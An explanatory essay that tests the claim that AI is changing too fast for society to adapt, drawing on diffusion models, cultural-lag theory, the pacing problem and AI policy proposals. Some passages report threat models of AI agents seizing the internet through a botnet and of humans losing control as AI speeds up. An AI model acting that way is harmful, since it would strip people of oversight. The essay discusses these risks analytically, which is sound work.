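# Is AI changing too fast for society to adapt? What generational adoption of social media and AI shows

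## What the claim says and what would test it

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is changing too fast for society to adapt means that AI systems are improving and spreading faster than people, laws and organisations can adjust. Politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies all made some version of this claim in 2026. It is mostly about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. If the claim is true, there is a case for slowing AI down or for speeding up whatever is lagging behind it.

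In a July 2026 speech in Geneva, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI is spreading "faster than anyone — including the people building it — can keep up". That sentence compares two speeds without giving a figure for either. Keeping up could mean passing a law, retraining teachers, or just understanding what a new model does. His only figure for AI's speed comes a little later, when he says the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. This measures how quickly people start using AI, not how quickly the systems improve. He gives no figure for how quickly governments, schools or courts adapt.

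Other versions of the claim vary in how clearly they specify what is changing and what must adapt. GZERO Media's headline *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026) specifies neither. *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, by the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman (2026), narrows the slow side to plans. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that AI capabilities are outpacing "governments' ability to adapt", which indicates roughly what to measure. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closest to giving numbers. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, whereas they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He contrasts this with the several years that Congress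 can take to act. These intervals measure different things, so comparing them requires first deciding what Congress needed to do within those four years.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the claim needs four premises:

1. AI changes at some rate.
2. Society adapts at some slower rate.
3. The gap between the two does serious harm.
4. The gap will not close in time to prevent that harm.

The first two premises establish only a difference in speed, which may be harmless or even welcome. In the same speech, Guterres complains that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and hopes that AI could compress decades of development into years. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which speakers usually support with examples of harm. Guterres mentions machines that pose as children's friends and chatbots that steer children toward self-harm. These harms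 are serious, but the premise also requires that a quicker response from parents, schools or regulators would have prevented them. Some harms from AI might happen however fast institutions moved.

The fourth premise needs a deadline. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observes that societies typically do adapt to the risks of new technologies over time, citing the rise and later fall of pedestrian road collisions and of smoking in the United Kingdom. In both cases, a great many people died before society adapted. Whether that counts as "in time" depends on the harm. A school that spends three years learning how to set homework again can mostly make up the loss, whereas Guterres warns of lines that "once crossed, cannot be uncrossed". He also says that the opportunity to act will not last long, but does not specify a period.

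### Adoption, diffusion and adaptation

Take a fifteen-year-old who opens an account with a chatbot, and her school, which has no policy on chatbots.

Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to start using a technology, and surveys usually measure it as the share of people who report using it. The fifteen-year-old adopts a chatbot when she opens an account and starts using it. Diffusion is the technology's spread through a group, such as her year group as her classmates follow. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that presents AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet makes the same distinction and adds two earlier stages, invention (the development of new AI methods) and innovation (the making of products from them). If these stages run on different timescales, as the essay argues, the first premise is ambiguous until a speaker specifies which stage they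 mean. For example, a laboratory can improve its models every few months while the fifteen-year-old goes on using her chatbot for the same French homework.

She might do that once a term or for two hours every evening. A survey that asks only whether she uses AI would count her the same way in both cases. The two cases differ in intensity of use, which researchers measure in units such as days per week or share of working hours.

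Adaptation means the changes in skills, habits, norms, rules and organisations that let people gain from a technology and limit its harm. Bernardi and colleagues focus on the harm and define adaptation as reducing the expected damage from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. They deliberately hold diffusion fixed, so two schools could have the same number of pupils using chatbots, equally often, and still differ widely in how well they have adapted.

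Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures by where they act on the path from use to damage, and their scheme fits the school quite well. The school could make harmful use harder by having pupils write essays in class (avoidance). It could accept that pupils will use chatbots at home and teach them to catch invented facts (defence). Or it could arrange extra teaching for a pupil who has stopped learning to write (remedy). The school could take any of these measures after the trouble starts (reactive) or in anticipation of it (proactive). None of them requires the school to adopt AI itself.

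The school is an institution, meaning a lasting organisation or body of rules, as are a legislature, a court, a regulator, a scientific body, a firm, and the examination rules that the school works under. A researcher can count the school's missing policy, but it is fairly weak evidence about adaptation, because individual teachers may have rewritten all their assignments without waiting for the head, and another school may have a policy that nobody has read.

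### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion has a standard mathematical description. The share of people using a new technology tends to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a limit. Plotted against time this makes a stretched S, and the usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^-(a+bt))

Here t is time in years and e is the constant 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. With b held fixed, a larger a shifts the whole curve earlier. The number b sets how fast the share climbs. The share grows fastest when it reaches half of K, at t = -a/b.

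The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted this curve to the spread of hybrid seed, bred by crossing different lines of corn, across American states and farming districts. He summarized the spread in each district with three numbers. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, gives a way to interpret b. When b is 1.0, hybrid seed goes from 12% to 88% of the corn acreage in four years, and when b is 0.5, the same rise takes eight. This follows from rearranging the formula as ln(share / (K - share)) = a + bt. The left side is about -2 at 12% of the ceiling and about +2 at 88%, so bt has to grow by 4.

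The corn data also show that late adoption can reflect late supply rather than reluctance among farmers. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. The level at which adoption stopped rising also varied. By 1959 the Corn Belt was close to 100%, while the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%, because hybrid seed was unprofitable on much of that land. The low ceiling there reflected a sensible decision, and Griliches notes that better hybrids could raise it.

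The adoption rate also depends on what is counted. Iowa farmers typically tried hybrid seed on a small fraction of their land first, so the percentage of farmers who had adopted it ran well ahead of the percentage of acres planted with it. Chatbot adoption likewise differs depending on whether it is measured by accounts opened or hours of use.

A more awkward problem for anyone applying the curve to something new is that early data hardly constrain K, the ceiling. Suppose two technologies both have b = 1, one with a ceiling of 90% and a = -4, the other with a ceiling of 30% and a = -2.9. After one year they stand at 4.3% and 3.9%, a gap most surveys could not detect. After four years they stand at 45% and 22.5%. Someone who sees only the first year can tell that both are growing fast, but can say very little about where either will stop.

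### Age, period and cohort

Young people may use a technology more than old people do for any of three reasons, which lead to different forecasts. The difference in use is therefore not enough to conclude that one generation has adapted and another has not.

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 80% of a town's 20-year-olds and 30% of its 60-year-olds use a chatbot (the figures are invented). The gap could be an age effect, which comes from people's stage of life, perhaps because 20-year-olds have essays to write and many will stop using chatbots when they no longer do. Or it could be a cohort effect. A cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years, and those born around 2006 may have picked up the habit early and may keep it as they age. A second survey in 2036 would help distinguish these explanations. If use among people born in 2006 has dropped to 50% while 80% of the new 20-year-olds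 use a chatbot, age looks like the better explanation. If use among people born in 2006 is still 80%, cohort looks like the better explanation. If use has risen at every age, perhaps because phone makers built a chatbot into every handset, that points to a period effect, which comes from events that affect everyone at the same time.

Even repeated surveys can't fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year. Birth year is survey year minus age, so an analyst can always redescribe a steady trend in one of the three as trends in the other two. Choosing between those descriptions requires an outside assumption.

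Through cohort effects, a population's habits can change even if no individual's do. Suppose the town has 500 older adults, of whom 30% use a chatbot, and 500 younger ones, of whom 80% do. Overall use is 55%. If 100 of the older adults die, 100 teenagers reach adulthood, and both groups keep their old rates, overall use rises to 60%. This process, called cohort replacement, bears directly on the second premise because its pace depends on births and deaths. A society that adapted only in this way would need decades, while one in which people of all ages change their habits can adapt within a year or two.

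### Telling a testable claim from a frame

The claim is testable if it specifies which rates of AI change and social adaptation it compares, when the gap between them becomes serious, and what result would count against it. A testable version for schools might be that by the end of 2028, more than half of a country's 13- to 17-year-olds will use chatbots for schoolwork every week, fewer than half of its secondary schools will have changed how they set and mark work, and pupils at the unchanged schools will do clearly worse in supervised exams than similar pupils at the other schools. This prediction would fail if most schools had changed by then, or if pupils at the unchanged schools did just as well. Neither result would show whether courts or hospitals are keeping up, since institutions can adapt at different speeds.

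Some published statements are partly testable. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Because he gives a time frame, tests of what AI agents can do by September 2027 will provide evidence about his claim. But he says only that agents could be capable of this, so a year without such a takeover would not refute it.

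A frame is a way of presenting a matter that shapes what counts as the problem and which remedies seem natural. The clearest sign that "too fast" is being used as a frame is that no outcome would change the verdict. Someone using it this way would say that a school has panicked if it bans chatbots, given in if it allows them, and reacted too slowly if it waits for guidance. They would also treat high adoption as proof that AI is overwhelming people and low adoption as proof that people are failing to adapt.

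Ruling out every comparison can have a similar effect. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Bill Gates calls the analogy with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading" because, he says, AI is the first technology that can think like a human. He may well be right. But according to Open Magazine's *Bill Gates warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits*, he also holds that workers will have less time to adapt than in earlier transitions, and nobody can check this without measuring those transitions. Even if they are a poor guide to the future, "less time" has no meaning without them or some other baseline.

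The UN panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That can be a good reason to act early, just as people buy insurance before they know whether they will need it. But it isn't evidence that the gap exists, and anyone who relies on this argument should say which early signs would be reassuring.

"AI is too fast for institutions" and "institutions are too slow for AI" describe the same gap but suggest different remedies. The first suggests slowing the laboratories, as Amodei proposes, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The second suggests working on the institutions, which is closer to what Bernardi and colleagues recommend. Measuring the gap would not be enough to choose between the remedies, because the choice also depends on each one's drawbacks and whether it would work.

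So one statement can be both a testable claim and a frame. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is unusually open about this, calling "AI is normal technology" a description, a prediction and a prescription. Guterres's speech also mixes claims and frames. Researchers can check its figure of a billion users in two years. Its description of AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" presents companies as experimenters and the public as their subjects. Someone could accept the figure and reject that description, so finding a frame in a speech does not show that the speech is wrong.

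There are three competing views of the claim. The first is that technology changes faster than the institutions meant to govern it, a pattern that the sociologist William Ogburn called cultural lag and that writers on regulation call the pacing problem. The second is that "too fast" is a rhetorical frame people apply to one new technology after another, so opinion polls on AI's speed may reflect a mood more than a measured gap. The third is that AI spreads through working life over decades, slowly enough for society to adapt.

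## The view that technology outruns institutions

People who hold this view usually begin with how institutions correct mistakes. A product harms somebody, others notice a pattern, researchers look for the cause, legislators argue over a remedy, and courts spend years deciding what the new law means. These steps take roughly as long for a fast-changing technology as for a slow one, because people have to gather evidence and persuade each other. If the technology changes several times in the meantime, the eventual rule fits a product that nobody sells any more, and the process has to start again for its successor. Even a good rule comes too late for people who have already suffered irreversible harm.

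### Ogburn and the injured workers

William Ogburn published this view in 1922. He separated material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from what he called adaptive culture, the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to material conditions. He hypothesized that in modern times material culture usually changes first. Adaptive culture follows after a delay, and until it does, people live with arrangements that suited the old conditions better. He allowed for exceptions. He thought people could in principle prepare for a change beforehand, though only with a great deal of planning and prediction.

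His main test case was compensation for workers injured in American industry. When most work was done by hand, accidents were few, and an injured man could sue whoever was at fault. Machinery multiplied the accidents. From the 1840s, American courts did not hold employers liable if the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless himself, or had been injured through a colleague's carelessness. Workmen's compensation laws, which give injured workers almost automatic payments without a lawsuit, dealt with much of this problem. Five states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them by 1921.

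Ogburn also needed a starting date to measure the delay, but nobody had counted industrial accidents in the 1870s. He estimated 3,500 deaths in 1870 by applying an annual death rate of one per thousand, derived from 1913 figures, to the 3.5 million men then in industrial work. He thought that was plenty to justify compensation. He dated the need for compensation to between 1850 and 1870 and the response to around 1915, a lag of about half a century. On the same assumptions, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

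The end of that interval comes from counting statutes, but the beginning is a judgement about when the country should have acted. It is also unclear whether speed was the problem. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain and France in the 1890s, while their own industries were mechanising. Ogburn's explanation, which fits this rather well, is that industrial workers needed the change but society as a whole had to make it, including people who would pay for it and saw no benefit for themselves. He also mentions procedural obstacles, such as state legislatures that mostly met every two years. Slower mechanisation would have injured fewer people during the wait, but it's hard to see why it would have made employers any more willing to pay.

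### Limits on people and on foresight

In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler applied the idea of lag to people rather than laws. He credited Ogburn with showing that parts of society change at different rates, and added that people can respond only so fast. He called the stress and disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time "future shock". He argued that change that comes too fast harms people even when they welcome each change.

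His best evidence came from medicine. Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had scored life events by how much adjustment people said each required: 100 for the death of a spouse, 20 for moving house, 13 for a holiday. Rahe and a Navy colleague, Ransom Arthur, then asked roughly 3,000 men on three cruisers about the past year and checked the ships' medical records after six months at sea. The tenth of the men with the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least. But the researchers counted changes in eating and sleeping as life events, and these can be early symptoms of illness. The other events were things like bereavements, debts and promotions, and a link between those and illness doesn't show that new technology makes anyone ill.

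Toffler cited a study of household appliances to show that technology itself was accelerating. Appliances introduced in the United States before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took eight. Part of that difference is probably an artefact. An appliance introduced in 1959 had at most 11 years to peak before the book came out, so the later group could not include recent appliances that were slow to peak.

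In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out a dilemma in a statement that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive. He argued that this happens because, among other reasons, other things develop around the technology (entrenchment), competitors race along the same path, and experts defend what they have already recommended. Planning can also entrench a technology. For example, energy planners forecast high demand and build large power stations to meet it, consumers get used to plentiful supply, and the forecast demand appears.

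Collingridge drew his evidence from case studies, among them nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These were mostly slow technologies with long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, so planners found out about a mistake years after committing to it. His dilemma therefore supports the "too fast" claim only if people come to depend on a technology sooner than they learn what it does to them. AI may or may not meet that condition. A company can alter its chatbot overnight, which nobody can do with a dam, but it can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already on other people's computers. As Genus and Stirling describe it, he favoured making decisions easy to correct by keeping several options open and preferring small units with low fixed costs, which is different from asking everyone to slow down.

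### Exponential technology and incremental law

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, brought the argument back to law under the name "the pacing problem". In their version, legislation, agency rules and court rulings lag behind technology. Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, gives figures for how fast science and technology have grown. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years for 250 years. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, held 606 sequences in 1982 and more than 108 million in 2009.

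Marchant and colleagues illustrate the slowness of institutions with laws that assume a fixed state of knowledge. For example, the US Congress tied pollution requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Once the agency revised it, enforcing the old requirements would have been absurd. Marchant also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades, which is an empirical question.

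The ozone case shows careless drafting more than rapid change, because Congress itself had ordered the revisions. The growth figures are also hard to convert into legal work. Doubling every 15 years for 250 years multiplies the number of journals about a hundred-thousandfold, but that doesn't mean legislatures needed to pass a hundred thousand times as many laws. Marchant's conclusion is milder than one might expect. He sees two options, slowing science or improving the law's capacity to adapt. He thinks the first is very unlikely for anything with economic or military value, so he recommends measures such as faster rulemaking, specialised courts and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

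Larry Downes had put the contrast more starkly in 2009, in his "law of disruption": "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer, who quotes this in an essay for The Bridge (2018), gives three causes. Computing power keeps getting cheaper and inventors keep combining it with other tools, the public quickly comes to expect the results, and American government has accumulated so many old rules that it struggles to change any of them. As an example of the law arriving late, Thierer cites the attempt to break up Microsoft, which he says the market made pointless when Firefox and Chrome emerged as rivals to its browser. The dates don't fit his account very well, because Microsoft and the Justice Department settled in 2001, before Firefox came out in 2004 and Chrome in 2008.

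People who think institutions lag behind technology have not always concluded that technology should slow down. Thierer thinks the gap is generally good because it stops outdated rules from blocking useful inventions, and Downes largely agrees. Some legal scholars reject the idea that law trails behind technology.

### The adaptive-limit argument

Cleo Nardo did draw that conclusion for AI in 2023, in an argument short enough to number:

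1. There is an adaptive limit, a maximum rate at which the economy can adapt to new technology.
2. Going beyond the limit generally brings no social or economic benefit.
3. Going beyond it brings serious risks and costs.
4. AI is growing faster than the limit.
5. Therefore people should slow AI's growth.

The first premise rests on how economies absorb a shock. When workers start using a chatbot, output rises, prices fall, new kinds of business become viable and people change jobs. Contracts and slow-moving prices spread these adjustments over years. Nardo thinks the second premise follows because most of the gains arrive only after the adjustments have happened. The need to reorganise staff holds companies back, and a better chatbot does little to speed that up. OpenAI could therefore have released GPT-4 between 2028 and 2033 with the same benefits. For the third premise, Nardo points to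 unemployment, inflation, fraud and, in the most extreme case, human extinction.

The fourth premise contrasts the speed of AI releases with the time needed to adjust to them. GPT-4 appeared in Microsoft's Bing about three months after the model behind the first ChatGPT. Nardo puts the adjustment period at 5 to 10 years, a "rough intuition" based on how long familiar things take: a degree takes three to six years, people change jobs every five to ten, and big government projects take two to ten. The proposed remedy is to cap growth in the computation used for training at 58% a year, which means doubling every 18 months. Under that cap, GPT-4 would have come out in March 2029 instead of March 2023.

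Most of the objections in the comments went to the second premise. One reader pointed out that adjustment periods don't have to queue up. A firm that starts with AI late will go straight to the best model available, much as developing countries skipped landlines, and will waste nothing on adapting to the weaker ones. Another thought a much better model would help programmers and writers within a month, to which a third replied that this was true of enthusiasts and that the average American would take years. There was also the worry that rival countries would simply build the technology first. And one commenter doubted that the economy could adapt at any speed, because AI threatens the service jobs that took in workers displaced from farms and factories. (People said much the same about steam engines, came the answer.)

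Nardo answered the queueing objection by arguing that total disruption still matters. If the first ChatGPT eventually moved 10% of labour into different work and GPT-4 another 4%, society would cope better with the changes over 5 to 10 years than over three months. This is hard to reconcile with the second premise, because if firms take years to reorganise, they will spread that 4% over years whatever the release date. To show that faster progress is dangerous, the argument has to assume that firms reorganise quickly, although it relies on their slowness to show that faster progress is useless.

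The view that technology outruns institutions is partly defensible if each harm is considered separately. An insurance company may need five years to redesign its jobs around a new AI model, while a fraudster can use the model the day it is released. But this means there is no single limit on how fast society can adapt, and capping the growth of all AI training is a blunt way to deal with fraud.

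### Speed and human control

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart (2024) make a different argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). They start from the claim that AI may very rapidly change technology and society. To choose well, people need time to notice a problem, understand it and compare responses. As events speed up, people deliberately choose less and less of what happens, perhaps in the end almost nothing. If humans stop steering the future, it will probably turn out badly by human standards.

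Their analogy is a car's stopping distance. A driver who takes one second to react travels about 13 metres before braking at 30 miles an hour, and about 31 metres at 70. Better brakes don't shorten that distance. Similarly, good laws and well-funded regulators only help after somebody has decided to use them.

"Speed" can mean four things here. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than comparable inventions did, AI may speed up the development of other technologies such as weapons, or society as a whole may change faster. These can occur separately. For example, a trading program acts in milliseconds whether or not anyone improves it this year.

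AI Impacts also lists counterarguments. One is that the argument seems to count against a wide range of technologies, without helping to identify the ones worth worrying about. Another is that deliberate steering may not have played much part in civilisation's survival so far. A third is that AI will also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as automatic braking does in a car. Automatic braking might well prevent a crash, but it doesn't restore human choice, because the system brakes before the driver has decided anything. So this objection is a much stronger reply to people who fear disaster than to people who mind losing control for its own sake.

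### A measured rate for AI

People who hold this view can now cite a figure to support their claim that AI systems are improving unusually quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to how long the people took, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

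In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Ogburn complained of legislatures that met every two years. Between two of their sessions, models would go from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a hundred hours.

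This is a far better measurement than an appliance's peak production or a count of journals, because it tracks what the systems can do and others can repeat the tests. But the tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from ones with checkable answers, which a good deal of human work lacks. METR does find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but can't as easily put it on the same scale. A 50% success rate is also low for many purposes, and the tasks a model can do reliably are shorter.

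For a claim about society, the bigger limitation is that a time horizon doesn't measure how many people use a model, what they use it for or whether anyone is worse off. A horizon that is a hundred times longer also doesn't mean a hundred times more work for lawmakers. A law that makes developers liable for damage could apply unchanged to models with one-hour and hundred-hour horizons, while a rule written around one company's current product might be useless within months.

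### Proposals to pace AI

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. If AI does the research, the people who used to do it no longer set the pace, and a government that wanted to slow it down would need a way to do so that rivals would also accept.

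Dario Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation for the leading laboratories. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment (getting the model to do what its developers intend). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

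At METR's rate, a doubling takes about 110 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days covers roughly half to four-fifths of one. That could give testers enough time to find a dangerous ability before the model is used to build its successor, so the wait makes sense as a way to help evaluators keep up. It wouldn't do much for the slower institutions in the original complaint. Schools can't rewrite a curriculum in 90 days. Congress would first have to pass the law that creates the wait, and Amodei himself says Congress can take several years to act.

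### The unmeasured side

The figures for how fast society changes are much weaker than those for how fast AI changes. Ogburn counted statutes to find when the American lag ended, but had to decide for himself when it began. Toffler admitted that researchers could measure the flow of blood through the body far better than the flow of a rumour through society. Downes says "incrementally" without giving a number, and Nardo's 5 to 10 years is an intuition.

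Even the durations people do cite are mostly the lengths of procedures, which don't show how quickly institutions can change. A degree takes several years, but a lecturer can change next week's seminar. A two-year congressional term doesn't mean a bill must take two years. Ogburn's case suggests that a society may not adapt at a single speed. American states took about half a century to start passing compensation laws, but then nearly all of them did so within ten years, so an average would describe neither period.

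A formal model can calculate how the gap between technology and institutions grows, but it needs a measured rate of institutional adaptation. Measuring that rate would mean choosing a specific task, such as writing workable rules for chatbot use in exams, and recording how long it takes in many places, how well the rules work, and whether later rounds go faster. Without such figures, a 3.6-month doubling time shows that AI is improving very quickly, but not how far behind institutions are.

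## The view that "too fast" is a rhetorical frame

Many people are sure that AI is changing too fast for institutions to adapt, though nobody has properly measured how fast institutions adapt to it. Some sceptics attribute this certainty to habit, noting that people have said much the same about many earlier technologies. They add that lawyers have told a misleading story about law lagging behind inventions, and that people use this story to defend contradictory policies.

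### Radio, film and the cycle of panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared many of them to chronic alcoholics. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), opens with Preston's article because hardly anyone worries about radio now. Many parents would much rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

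The alarm had some basis in how quickly radio spread. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 1.5 million a year later and 44 million by 1940. Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, wrote in 1935 that no lock could keep this intruder out of the home. But she noticed that parents had reacted in the same way to films, cars, telephones, sensational newspapers, comic strips and cheap paperbacks, all within fairly recent memory.

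Orben explains the repetition as a four-stage cycle, which she names after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push a boulder up a hill for ever.

In the first stage, a panic begins as a new technology takes up more and more of children's time and adults link it to a problem that already worries them, such as delinquency or depression. Orben thinks this happens easily because many people believe in technological determinism, the idea that technology is the main cause of social change and that society can do little to steer it. In a 1990s survey she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

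In the second stage, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to investigate it. Politicians gain publicity by standing up for children, and a technology is often an easier target than poverty or bad schools. Senator Estes Kefauver raised his profile in 1954 by investigating comic books. Restrictions on comics followed, but teenage aggression continued, and people later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

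In the third stage, researchers repeat work already done on earlier technologies. They usually begin by asking how the technology as a whole affects children as a whole, as Preston did with radio and film, and later find that this question is too crude. The Payne Fund studies of 1933 examined whether the effects of films depended on a child's sex, age, past experience and predispositions, and a 1941 study examined how age changed the effects of radio. Because researchers had no shared theory through which to pass on these lessons, those studying television and then video games started with the crude question again.

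In the fourth stage, the evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology attracts attention, and the cycle restarts. People moved on from radio and film to comics and television without reaching a verdict on the older media.

Orben's account gives a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of harm, since it describes how alarm would arise whether or not a technology was harmful. It is much weaker as evidence that the alarms were wrong. She picked famous panics rather than a sample of all new technologies, so her cases can't show how often such fears turn out to be justified. And if a panic ends because people get distracted, its ending doesn't show that the technology was harmless. Her cases are also mostly about children's leisure, and it isn't obvious that they apply to AI's possible effects on courts or jobs.

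She doesn't conclude that everyone should calm down, either. She takes Collingridge's dilemma seriously, and she urges researchers to build on studies of earlier technologies instead of starting again, and to produce evidence faster. Sceptics can therefore cite her paper against the "too fast" claim, but it also contains a version of that claim, in which psychology is the institution that can't keep up.

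### Does technology drive law?

In January 2016, officials, company representatives and researchers met in Washington to discuss policy for autonomous systems, including driverless cars. The company representatives pointed out that ordinary cars could already park themselves. Others talked about jobs, traffic and city planning. In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones (2017) argues that they were really disagreeing about regulation, because the case for new rules depended on whether driverless cars were new.

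Jones tested the idea that some technologies are so novel that their features force the law to change. She reasoned that, if so, much the same sequence should follow wherever such a technology arrives. The technology should strain society, lawyers should try the existing rules and find them inadequate, and legislators or judges should then change those rules. She looked for this sequence in several technologies that people have called exceptional.

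The first was printing. Bi Sheng invented movable type in China about four hundred years before Gutenberg, and Korea led in the technique by 1234. It spread little in either country because their writing systems had so many characters that carved woodblocks and handwriting remained more practical. In Europe, printers soon obtained local monopolies on particular books, but the first copyright laws came centuries later. Jones argues that this delay was not simply a case of law lagging behind technology, because copyright also depended on ideas about authorship and ownership that did not come with the press.

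Jones disputes a story, popular among American lawyers, that Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in 1890 because cheap cameras had let everyone pry into other people's lives. The Kodak of that time cost $25, plus $10 each time the owner sent it away to have the film developed. The one-dollar Brownie, which made cameras widely affordable, came out in 1900. Warren and Brandeis wrote before cheap cameras were common, and newspaper gossip annoyed them at least as much as photography did.

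Other countries took different approaches. In 1867, two decades before the Kodak, the novelist Alexandre Dumas went to court in Paris over photographs of himself with his mistress. He had sold the rights to them, but the court held that someone who had consented to exposure could withdraw that consent to protect his dignity. English judges asked whether the two parties had a relationship of confidence, and gave little weight to how the information was captured.

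Computers are the most useful of Jones's cases, because several rich countries were dealing with the same machines at the same time. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law for automated processing in 1970. Sweden's 1973 law required permission before anyone put personal records into machine-readable form, and France passed a national law in 1978. In the United States, a government committee recommended in 1973 that Congress protect all personal records, on paper or on computer. Congress passed rules for federal agencies the next year, but never the general law the committee wanted. Jones attributes the difference to politics and history. In her account, Europeans had recent experience of atrocities and of what states could do with personal information, while Americans tended to see computers as a cure for waste and bias.

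Drones follow a similar pattern, and they posed a much newer problem for privacy lawyers in America than in Germany. The US Federal Aviation Administration banned commercial drones until it could write rules for them, and three states declared moratoriums. Britain added drones to its existing code for surveillance cameras. Germany applied the rules it already had on data and on people's right to control images of themselves.

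Jones concludes that technology does not drive law. She thinks judges, regulators and legislators help decide what a technology is, a process she calls the legal construction of technology. In one of her examples, American and Canadian patent law used almost identical wording, but the United States granted a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer and Canada's Supreme Court refused one. Countries have also treated social media differently. American platforms developed under Section 230, a 1996 law that largely frees websites from liability for what users post, whereas other countries have held platforms responsible once they know that a post is illegal. In *Constructing AI Speech*, Margot Kaminski and Jones have since applied the same approach to the text and speech that AI systems produce.

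The case studies are strong evidence against the idea that a technology's features dictate a particular law. They are weaker evidence against the pacing problem, which requires only that the rules arrive late. Someone who believes in the pacing problem could accept every fact Jones gives about computers and still say that American privacy law is now half a century behind. But they could no longer say that computers were simply too fast for legislatures, because several European legislatures kept up. The German response to drones also suggests that a country can do much of its adapting in advance, through general rules that cover machines nobody has built yet.

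Jones admits that her approach isn't designed to detect a technology's actual effects. She still thinks it is reasonable to start from a new technology, identify a social problem and ask which laws need to change.

### What people mean by "lag"

People who say that law is losing a race with technology treat both as runners whose positions could be measured. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to this picture but thinks it is partly right, since legal problems tend to arise with technologies that let people do new things. In vitro fertilisation raised many legal questions, while the electric can opener raised none, because people could already open cans.

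She sorts the problems into four types, which a school's rules on homework can illustrate:

- **There is no suitable rule.** The school may need a new one that says when pupils can use chatbots. Railways, similarly, endangered workers and neighbours in ways that called for special laws.
- **Nobody is sure how an old rule applies.** A pupil asks a chatbot to check her spelling, and her teachers disagree about whether this is cheating. In the mid-twentieth century, lawyers wondered whether a computer printout could count as evidence in court.
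- **The rule covers too much or too little.** A ban on help from "another person" misses the chatbot altogether.
- **The rule rests on something that is no longer true.** The school gives marks for essays written at home because they used to show that a pupil could write.

These problems take different amounts of time to solve. The head can settle the spelling question in an afternoon, but replacing home essays might take a year or more of work with an exam board. Calling the school "behind" doesn't distinguish between them, and calling the law behind on AI is vague in the same way. Jones reports a related point from Kaminski, that AI raises different questions for copyright law than for free speech law, so the same country can be up to date in one and confused in the other.

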